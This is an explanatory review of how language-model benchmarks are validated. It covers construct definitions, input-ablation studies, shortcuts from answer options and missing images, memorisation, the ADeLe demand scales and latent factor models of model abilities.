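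SuperGLUE's paper mentioned abilities such as causal reasoning without defining them or explaining how they contribute to language understanding. HELM's paper defined accuracy as an umbrella term for standard accuracy measures, which confuses accuracy itself with ways of measuring it. HELM also used BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, although nobody had written them for that purpose and the paper did not explain why they would suit it. One of its bias measures counted words associated with different groups in a model's answers and compared the totals with an equal share for each group. Liu and colleagues found little justification for the choice of groups or for treating equal shares as the ideal. The benchmarks' designers often gave no better reason for their choice of metrics than that earlier work had used them.

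Liu and colleagues examined a small sample of three benchmarks and read only the papers that introduced them, without the accompanying websites or code. They found gaps in the published arguments, but those gaps do not establish that the benchmarks measured the wrong things.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

A much larger study suggests that such gaps are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper.

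| What the paper included | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so the highest figure falls to about 41% if it includes only papers that defined their subject in a way most experts would accept. The figure for evidence is also based on a lenient standard, because it includes papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

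Without statistics, readers can't tell whether a difference between two scores is likely to be due to chance. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 items correctly and another answers 83. If the items are a random sample and each model had its own set, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. A comparison on the same items can be more precise, but readers can judge how precise it is only if someone reports the uncertainty.

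Designers often chose test items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they took all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger ones.

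Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
2. Keep other abilities, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Report the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models may have seen the items in training, and keep some items secret.
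6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Bean and colleagues try these out on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that its makers describe as a test of informal reasoning. The makers wrote new problems and reported the variation between repeated runs, but did no error analysis. Models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which probably means some models had seen the originals. The problems mix reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each a problem requires. They judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but think its makers should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly.

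The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at these conferences, and most of the papers had one main reviewer. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but statistical tests are too scarce for reviewer disagreement to explain it.

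### Should a machine have to read like a person?

Kintsch developed his model to explain human readers, and a machine might comprehend a text in some other way, so failing a system for lacking a human memory or skipping the integration stage would be unfair. Sugawara and colleagues reply that they use the theory to describe the behaviour that a test should measure. They leave open how a system produces that behaviour, and do not want machines to imitate human reading.

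In the example of the turtle and the fish, Kintsch and Rawson think most readers picture the scene and see that the turtle is higher. But they note that a reader could also infer this from the general rule that anything on top of the log must be higher than anything beneath it. Either method is enough to answer a question about which animal is higher. The template of Dunietz and colleagues is even easier to defend on these grounds, because it is based on what the system's users need. A lawyer needs to know what happened to a client, in what order and why, whatever kind of reader prepares the summary.

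The reply is harder to reconcile with the substantive aspect, because designers can't check whether a system produces its answers by the intended process unless they specify that process. If they specify the human one, they impose the theory after all.

One solution is to specify what an answer must depend on, without specifying the steps for reaching it. For the question about the princess's mother, the answer should depend on the escape having succeeded because she was asleep. The answer should change if the passage is edited so that this is no longer true, but not if only the colour of the tower changes. A person, a language model or a program built on logical rules could meet this condition, but a program that always picks the most likely ending for an escape story could not.

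Human readers can still be a poor guide to which items a test needs. Exam writers leave out what every student finds obvious, and Dunietz and colleagues warn that machines may lack that knowledge. The researchers also point out that an examiner can safely assume a good deal about what people must know to do well on a multiple-choice test, but can't assume the same of a machine.

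## How can one find out which abilities a test really requires?

One way to check whether a question requires a skill is to remove what the skill works on and see whether a test-taker can still answer. Researchers call this input ablation, and taking the pronouns out of the story of the princess is a small example. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure and applied it to ten reading tests in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), a year before the position paper.

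### Removing what a skill needs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Name a skill, *s*, such as using the order of words in a sentence.
2. Devise a change, σ, that removes what the skill needs from an item, *x*. For word order, σ shuffles the words within each sentence of the passage.
3. Give a model, *f*, the original item. If its answer matches the accepted answer, *y*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*, give it the changed item too.
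4. If the model is right again, so that *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, count the item as solvable without *s*.

The result is informative in only one direction. As with the robot controller that walked without sensors, one success is enough to show that the item does not require the skill, luck aside. A failure shows only that this model needed the word order, since another might manage without it. Unlike the controller, which lacked an ability by design, the model here may have the skill in full, and the changed item simply gives it nothing to work on. (Removing parts of the model is a different technique, which researchers use to study mechanisms.)

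The procedure also reveals nothing about items the model already gets wrong, so using a weak model leaves most of a test unexamined.

### Ten reading tests

Sugawara and colleagues chose 12 skills, six for reading and six for reasoning, which they linked to the two stages of Kintsch's theory. In five of the tests, the system copies its answer from the passage, and in the other five it chooses from options. They trained BERT-large, a strong system at the time, on each test's ordinary training items and then gave it the changed items. For the tags in the second row below, they also trained it on tagged text.

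| Change to the item | Average score, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Keep only the question word, such as "who" | 53.2% |
| Replace every word with a numbered part-of-speech tag | 47.4% |
| Shuffle all the words in the passage | 61.6% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Keep only content words, dropping words like "of" and "not" | 89.2% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
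| Drop pronouns | 99.1% |
| Drop causal words, such as "because" | 99.6% |

These findings about the tests still hold, although BERT is long out of date. If BERT could answer an item without word order, the item does not require word order, no matter which later model is tested on it.

The most surprising result with part-of-speech tags came on SQuAD v1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. BERT scored 61.2 with the tags and 91.5 with the original words on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the accepted one. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in 1858 in Lourdes. In the tagged version, "Virgin Mary" became noun7 noun8, "appear" became verb4 and "to" became prep4. The passage contained the same tags in a row, followed by noun27 noun28 noun29, which stood for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. BERT correctly gave those three nouns as its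 answer. It could do this by matching patterns, without knowing what any of the words meant.

The bottom rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. The average SQuAD v1.1 passage lost only 1.4 causal words, and a third of the items contained none. Writers can also convey a cause without any of these words, as in "the rain ruined the match". The high score therefore does not show that the items never require causal reasoning.

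On RACE, the test based on English exams for Chinese students, BERT scored 68.8% on the original items and 59.7% with the words shuffled within each sentence. It kept 87% of its score, but this is not the share of solved items that don't require word order, since BERT also scored 41.0% with no passage, partly because guessing among four options gives 25%. The intact passage added 27.8 points to that score and the shuffled passage added 18.7, so about two thirds of the passage's contribution remained after shuffling, which is still a lot for a reading test.

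An average can also hide a change in behaviour. About half the questions in SQuAD v2.0 have no answer in the passage, and the system should say so. With all the words in the passage shuffled, BERT kept 64% of its overall score, but it was mostly reporting that there was no answer. Its score on the answerable questions fell from 82.6 to 9.1, while its score on the unanswerable ones rose from 79.9 to 95.5.

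BERT's average score on shuffled sentences was 78.5% of its original score, but it rose to 91.8% when Sugawara and colleagues also trained the model on shuffled sentences. Many of the failures in the first run were therefore specific to that model, so they don't show which abilities the test requires.

### Could a person still answer?

To interpret these scores, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 items each from SQuAD v1.1 and RACE, all of which BERT had originally answered correctly. Annotators judged whether a person could find a reasonable basis for the answer in the changed item. There are four possible outcomes:

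- **People and the model can both answer.** The item is easy and does not need the skill.
- **Only people can answer.** The model was probably not solving the item the way people do.
- **Only the model can answer.** It may be using a pattern that people do not notice.
- **Neither can answer.** The item may really require the skill.

With only content words left, people could answer 95% of the RACE items and BERT 90%, so most of these were easy. When the words of the passage were shuffled, people could answer 30% and BERT 75%. One of these items was about a teacher called Chris Ulmer, and the right option was that he praises his students one by one. A person could not work this out from the shuffled passage, but BERT still chose the right option. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that it had picked up on biases in the options and in how they relate to the passage.

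The sample favours the model, because it contains only items that the model had already solved, and the gap is only nine questions out of 20. But the gap shows why human judgement can't replace testing on machines, because an annotator who relied on intuition would have said that most of these items needed an intact passage.

### Guessing back what is missing

The one-way logic has an exception. If a reader restores the missing material and uses it to answer, the item does require the skill, even though the procedure counts it as solvable without it. For example, anyone who reads "she climbed down south wall" can supply the missing "the".

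Sugawara and colleagues checked for this on the same 40 items. Annotators could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD items and 15% of the RACE items, but never needed those words to answer. They could almost never restore shuffled or tagged text.

Large language models are much better than these human annotators at some kinds of restoration. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences and asked GPT-4 to restore them. GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to recover the original by about 95%. When it answered questions about scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of its performance. To allow for guessing, Cao and colleagues calculated this figure after subtracting the score GPT-4 got when random letters replaced the real ones.

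They left the words in their original order, though, and the evidence on word order is more mixed. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to unscramble sentences. The models exactly restored about 23% of fully shuffled sentences averaging 12 words, but almost none averaging 47. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested larger models on scrambled set expressions. These models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the exact order.

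Models may not need to restore the word order to find the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received worked reasoning for AIME mathematics exam problems, with all the words of the reasoning shuffled, and extracted the right answer 62% to 90% of the time. When random words replaced the original ones, they did so less than 3% of the time.

A high score on shuffled passages can therefore mean either that the items don't need word order or that the model has rebuilt it. A designer can ask the model to write out the original passage and check the result, but a model that can do this may not have done it while answering. It is safer to make a change that no model can undo. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so shuffling destroys the information about who chased whom. A model could still guess that the dog did the chasing, since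 dogs usually do, but it would be wrong whenever the passage said the cat did.

### Multiple choice without the question

A more drastic change is to remove a whole part of the item. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. They used 1,000 items each from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

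Training makes the effect stronger. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
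| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to spot. Without the training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so prompting alone can miss many of the clues in the options.

It is less clear what we can conclude about the items from these successes. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is clearly a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly.

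Balepur and colleagues looked for such strategies in 180 samples of reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC items from the options alone. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the question. When they tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if they got the item right and 9% if they got it wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

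The difference can change one's conclusion about a whole benchmark. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks in *BenchMarker* and counted a shortcut only when strong models answered from the options without correctly inferring the question. Under this criterion, the proportion of items with a shortcut in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 83% to 6%. These figures are estimates because the language model that compared the inferred questions with the real ones agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

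Whether the stricter count is right depends on what the item is meant to test. If it is meant to test knowledge of recycling, a model that infers the question has shown that knowledge and more. The item fails as a test of whether the model understands questions, because a test-taker can answer it without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues want to measure the ability to produce an answer, so any help from the options is a problem.

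Models may also ignore these clues when they have the full question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* by comparing 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they answered in their own words. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their other performance.

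Multiple-choice options help some models more than others. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on four medical benchmarks with and without the options, and found that removing them widened the average gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that chose a small model because of its multiple-choice score would overestimate how close that model was to the best.

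### Picture questions without the picture

The same approach works for tests of vision. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four then-leading models on questions from six image and video benchmarks, but left out the images without telling the models. The models kept 70–80% of their scores on average, and often described in detail images they had not been given.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. But each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. If we subtract that 20% from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 57%, which is still a serious problem for a test of vision.

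Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could not receive images, so a high score on this benchmark does not require looking at an X-ray.

Blind tests can also underestimate how many questions can be answered without the picture. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Designers often use that kind of instruction to find such questions, so they may leave many of them in the benchmark.

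A model's blind score can come from general knowledge or from quirks of the test, and the score alone does not show which. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a test into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been scored. The model's score before this training reflects what it already knew, and any improvement comes from patterns in the test.

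The training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which has questions about the layout of rooms in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". The training added 13.1 points on CV-Bench, another vision test. Among its questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 mentioned books, and books were the right answer in 60 of them. The training added nothing on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. It seems to have relied mostly on knowledge. Balancing the answers would help with the first two tests but not with MMMU, which needs images whose content a well-informed reader could not predict.

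Designers can write questions that models rarely answer correctly without the image. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) includes a set of basic questions that open models answered correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and only 5–9% without it.

A model may also rely on the image more than its final answers suggest. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing much of the image data barely lowered scores on a widely used benchmark. But a model's internal support for an answer could weaken even when the answer stayed the same. The ablation procedure counts only right and wrong answers, so it would miss that change.

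### When a model has seen the test

Memorisation is a more serious problem for input ablation. A test-taker who has memorised the answers can get an item right with any part of it removed, so a correct answer no longer shows that the item can be solved without that part. That inference is valid only for test-takers who have not seen the item.

Many models have had the chance to see test items during training. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online in the same or nearly the same words. Models scored 85% on the MMLU items that were online and 75% on the rest. But the average difference across the 12 benchmarks was small, and removing the items found online did not change the ranking of the ten models compared.

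It is hard to tell from a right answer whether a model has memorised the item. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *LastingBench* that GPT-4o could answer 41% of HotpotQA questions without the passages, and took this as a sign of leaked test data. But HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so a model could have learned many of the answers from Wikipedia itself. On a yes-or-no test like BoolQ, a model can also do well by guessing.

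Another of their tests is more convincing. It kept the passage but changed the question so that the original answer should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the changed HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o to 18%. Wherever those answers came from, the models were not reading the question carefully.

Remembering an item's wording does not guarantee a right answer, either. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) identified MMLU items that three older models could recite. The models' accuracy on these items was 47.2% lower than on the others. In *From Small to Large*, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their answer options, and models that reconstructed more also scored higher. Memorisation could explain this, but the same paper notes that an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

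### Making questions harder to bypass

In their position paper, Sugawara and colleagues recommend filtering and ablation to create shortcut-proof questions. The simplest filter removes every item that a model can answer with an essential part missing. Asadi and colleagues did this for three vision benchmarks, dropping each question that any of three models had answered without the image. This left only 23–26% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the benchmarks.

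This filter also removes good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the items, so the filter would remove nearly half of a perfect test. Scores on the remaining items are artificially low, because the filter has removed the models' lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered version of MicroVQA, which is worse than chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating such scores as absolute measures.

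Brown and colleagues guard against part of this problem by comparing their filter with random removal. They used patterns in the answers to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filter also changed what the test covered, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. They therefore released the result as a separate benchmark.

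A filter also protects only against the methods it is designed to catch. GoldenSwag consists of items from HellaSwag, an older test of common sense, selected partly to make it harder to succeed from the options alone. Without the question, prompted models did do worse on GoldenSwag, but the trained model that Chandak and colleagues used scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

A flawed question can be rewritten and kept in the test. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without seeing the question by choosing the one object that does not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked.

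Doing this at scale is difficult. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix the writing flaws in TruthfulQA items, the models introduced a new flaw in more than half of them. Some of the extra options in MMLU-Pro are also correct. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the accepted answer is "zero" and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change". Such an item lowers scores without requiring more ability.

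**Altered and fictional passages.** If a passage describes things that never happened, a model can't know the answer in advance. Sugawara and colleagues suggested using such passages in 2019, and Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tried it with careful controls in *MemoReason* (2026). They took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics, with 12 questions each, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each passage coherent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Each question had one factual version and ten fictional ones that required the same reasoning.

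On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the passage, all nine models did significantly worse with the fictional versions. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. But when the models got a fictional question wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so they were not just reciting facts. Familiar material seems to have helped them reason in some other way. That is harder to call a shortcut than reciting facts, because human readers also use what they know to build a situation model. The drop still shows that a score on famous topics overestimates how well a model will read about unfamiliar ones.

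This kind of test takes a lot of work to build. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours. Fresh news is another source of unfamiliar facts. In a check on *OKBench* (2025), which generates questions from recent articles, people who had not yet read the article guessed only 10% of the answers. However, news items have to be replaced as they age, because later models may have seen them in training.

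Designers can also remove the options and let models answer in their own words. Chandak and colleagues had a second model judge only whether each answer matched the accepted one. On mathematics problems, they compared its verdicts with those of a reliable checking program, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Even a very small grading model reached 0.97, while multiple-choice results for the same problems reached only 0.26. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20% without the options.

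This works only if a question has one right answer without its options. When Chandak and colleagues removed the questions that failed this condition, they lost more than half of the set, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague or multiple answers. Free-form answers do not protect against memorised questions either, because a model can write out a remembered answer as easily as choose one.

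## How can scores be put in terms people understand?

Even if a test has no shortcuts, so that no system can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure, the result is still a percentage. A reader can't tell from a score of 80% which items the system failed, whether they were the hard ones, or how the system will do on items outside the test.

### What an average leaves out

In an early attempt to do better, Burnell, Burden and colleagues' *Not a Number* (2022) described two imagined self-driving cars that complete the same share of their trips safely. One drives almost perfectly in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. A safety inspector could allow the first car out on clear days, but could not name any conditions in which the second was safe.

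An average also depends on the mix of items. Suppose a program finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward straight ahead, and the program gets all of these right, its success rate rises to 95% (1,050 of 1,100), even though it is no better at finding its way than before.

Burnell and colleagues proposed describing each item by the features that should make it harder and some that should make no difference. They tried this on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which programs moved around a simulated arena and attempted tasks from research on animal intelligence. They used the results of 68 programs on 99 of the simplest tasks, which only required reaching a reward in the open. The difficulty should have depended on the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the program or behind it, but not on its colour or whether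 it was on the left or the right.

Two of the programs, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and mostly failed where one would expect. Sparklemotion's results showed no clear pattern by reward size or distance, but it did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other.

The features also improved predictions when Burnell and colleagues used three quarters of the results to forecast the rest. Forecasts based on each program's average success rate had an error of 33.6%. A statistical model that also used the three relevant features reduced this to 20.6%, and adding colour and side lowered it only slightly further, to 19.7%.

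These features suit one kind of task. A history question, for example, has no distance to a reward, so each new type of test would need its own list of features, and someone would have to annotate the items again.

### Eighteen scales for any written question

A larger team, including three of the same researchers, looked for features that apply to any written question. Their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), presents 18 rubrics, each for rating how much of one thing a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs.

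The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared somewhere before, which matters because a model may have memorised a familiar one. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. An exercise with ten easy sums takes no more arithmetic skill than one with a single easy sum, but someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

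Each rubric runs from 0, for an item that demands none of the ability, to "5+", with a description and three example items for every level. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the levels with a psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Saying where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Es, given several statements about As, Bs, Cs and Ds, might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding minds. An item's levels on all the rubrics make up its demand profile. A separate figure shows how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

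Rating thousands of items by hand would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. They call the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of items and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

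This is good evidence that people and the model understand the rubrics similarly. It is weaker evidence that the ratings correctly describe what the items require, because the people and the model both judged the items by reading them. Raters could easily agree that a question needs careful reading even though a system can answer it with the words of the passage shuffled, as BERT did with many of the RACE items. Applying input ablation to a sample of highly rated items could catch some of these mistakes.

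### From success rates to an ability profile

The same scales can describe a model. The procedure for one scale has four steps:

1. Give the model every item in the collection.
2. At each level of the scale, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than that level.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Find the level at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the model's ability on that scale.

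Without the second step, a model could fail a level 3 science question because it also requires level 5 mathematics, and that failure would lower the model's science score. Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, the second step left 3,785 items for knowledge of natural science. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. This means it has an even chance of getting an item at level 4.3 right, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the 699 items at level 5 would bring the model's average below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at level 5 would not change.

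The ability figures depend on one assumption that doesn't come from the items. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to each curve, representing failure on everything at level 20, and give this point half of the total weight. Every model presumably fails at some level of difficulty. But when a strong model still gets many level 5 items right, its curve crosses 50% beyond the real data, and the artificial point strongly influences where.

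Zhou and colleagues give a made-up example of how to use the two kinds of profile. In it, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't help, just as someone with excellent logic may still not know the boiling point of ethanol. If the item's second demand were 2 instead of 4, the system would have about an even chance, since an ability is defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To answer reliably, it would need an ability higher than the demand, by a margin that depends on the steepness of the curve.

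Zhou and colleagues call this kind of explanation causal, which is too strong when two demands tend to rise together. In ADeLe, the demand for forming concepts and abstractions rises closely with the demands for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking. A model that fails items high on all three could lack any one of these abilities. To tell which, a tester would need items that are high on one scale and low on the others, and existing benchmarks contain few.

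### What the 20 benchmarks turned out to demand

Researchers can compare a benchmark's demand profile with what its designers say it measures, even before running a model. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark was sensitive, meaning that its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability in question, and specific, meaning that they demand little else. Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or the other.

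For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable use of most of the other abilities. Someone who scores badly on it may reason well but not know enough. Three tests of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate good systems from better ones. Messick thought a test could go wrong in two similar ways, by depending on something irrelevant or by missing part of the ability.

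Zhou and colleagues also profiled 15 models, the newest from around the end of 2024. Larger models generally had more knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding minds, though only about 300 items tested understanding minds. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, got 84.3% of the whole collection right, and some abilities were already above 5. Models have improved a lot since then, so the collection now needs much harder items. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding a second rubric for everything rated 5+, which would extend each scale to 10 without changing the older ratings.

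**Predicting success on new items.** Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor for each model that used an item's demand levels and guessability to estimate the probability that the model would succeed. They compared it with two predictors that used the item's wording. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a language model they had trained for this task.

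A predictor's score is how often it gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Tossing a coin would put the two items in the right order 50% of the time.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training items | 83.9% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| From tasks left out of training | 81.0% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
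| From benchmarks left out of training | 74.7% | 48.0% | 69.2% |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the trained language model, although training with them took four seconds instead of 300 hours. They did better than the language model on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word embeddings were no better than chance. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate there, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model.

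These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure was 82.6% for GPT-4o but only 71.0% for o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the collection had too few items that were hard for o1. This is a serious gap because people most want predictions about the newest models.

The predictor was also more complex than the table of four abilities. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so its inputs are easier to understand than how it reaches a prediction. Six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, so accurate prediction does not show that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities in a model.

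### Finding abilities in the scores themselves

A researcher can try to infer the abilities from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, instead of listing them in advance. Psychologists have long used latent factor models to do this with people's test scores. These models assume that a few hidden abilities, or factors, explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others.

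The simplest version has one factor. Each benchmark has a loading, which is the strength of its connection to the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between benchmarks A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The researcher can then estimate how much of the factor each model has, giving A the most weight. With dozens of benchmarks and several factors, no exact solution exists, so software looks for the loadings that fit the correlations most closely.

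The calculation produces loadings, but researchers have to name the factor themselves, and the same loadings can fit different names equally well. If A, B and C were tests of algebra, geometry and physics, one researcher might call the factor mathematical reasoning, while another might notice that all three have long questions and call it careful reading.

Factors also depend on which models are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues note that two analyses of language models, published within months of each other, found different factors. A model's ADeLe abilities come only from its own results, so testing other models doesn't change them.

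Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, identifies a further problem with applying these methods to language models. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the main factor is often a stand-in for model size (the number of parameters). Psychologists had no reason to allow for this when testing people, who have no parameter count. If a spelling test and a set of chess puzzles each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The analysis will then produce a shared factor, which a researcher might call general intelligence even though the parameter counts would provide the same information.

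A factor that rises with model size can be accurate, since larger models may be better at both spelling and chess. But it does not help anyone understand what larger models are better at.

Kearns discusses a different approach from computer science, a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues that condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. The most important of these numbers again mostly reflects model size. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so its numbers can reflect quirks of particular benchmarks rather than abilities.

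Kearns's thesis combines the two approaches in a structured capabilities model. A language model's size affects its abilities, its abilities affect its scores, and each score also contains some error. Kearns tested this on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of benchmark scores. The structured model removed the dominant factor that stood in for size, and it fitted the scores better than the usual latent factor model after adjusting for the complexity of each. It also predicted scores on left-out benchmarks better than the method by Ruan and colleagues.

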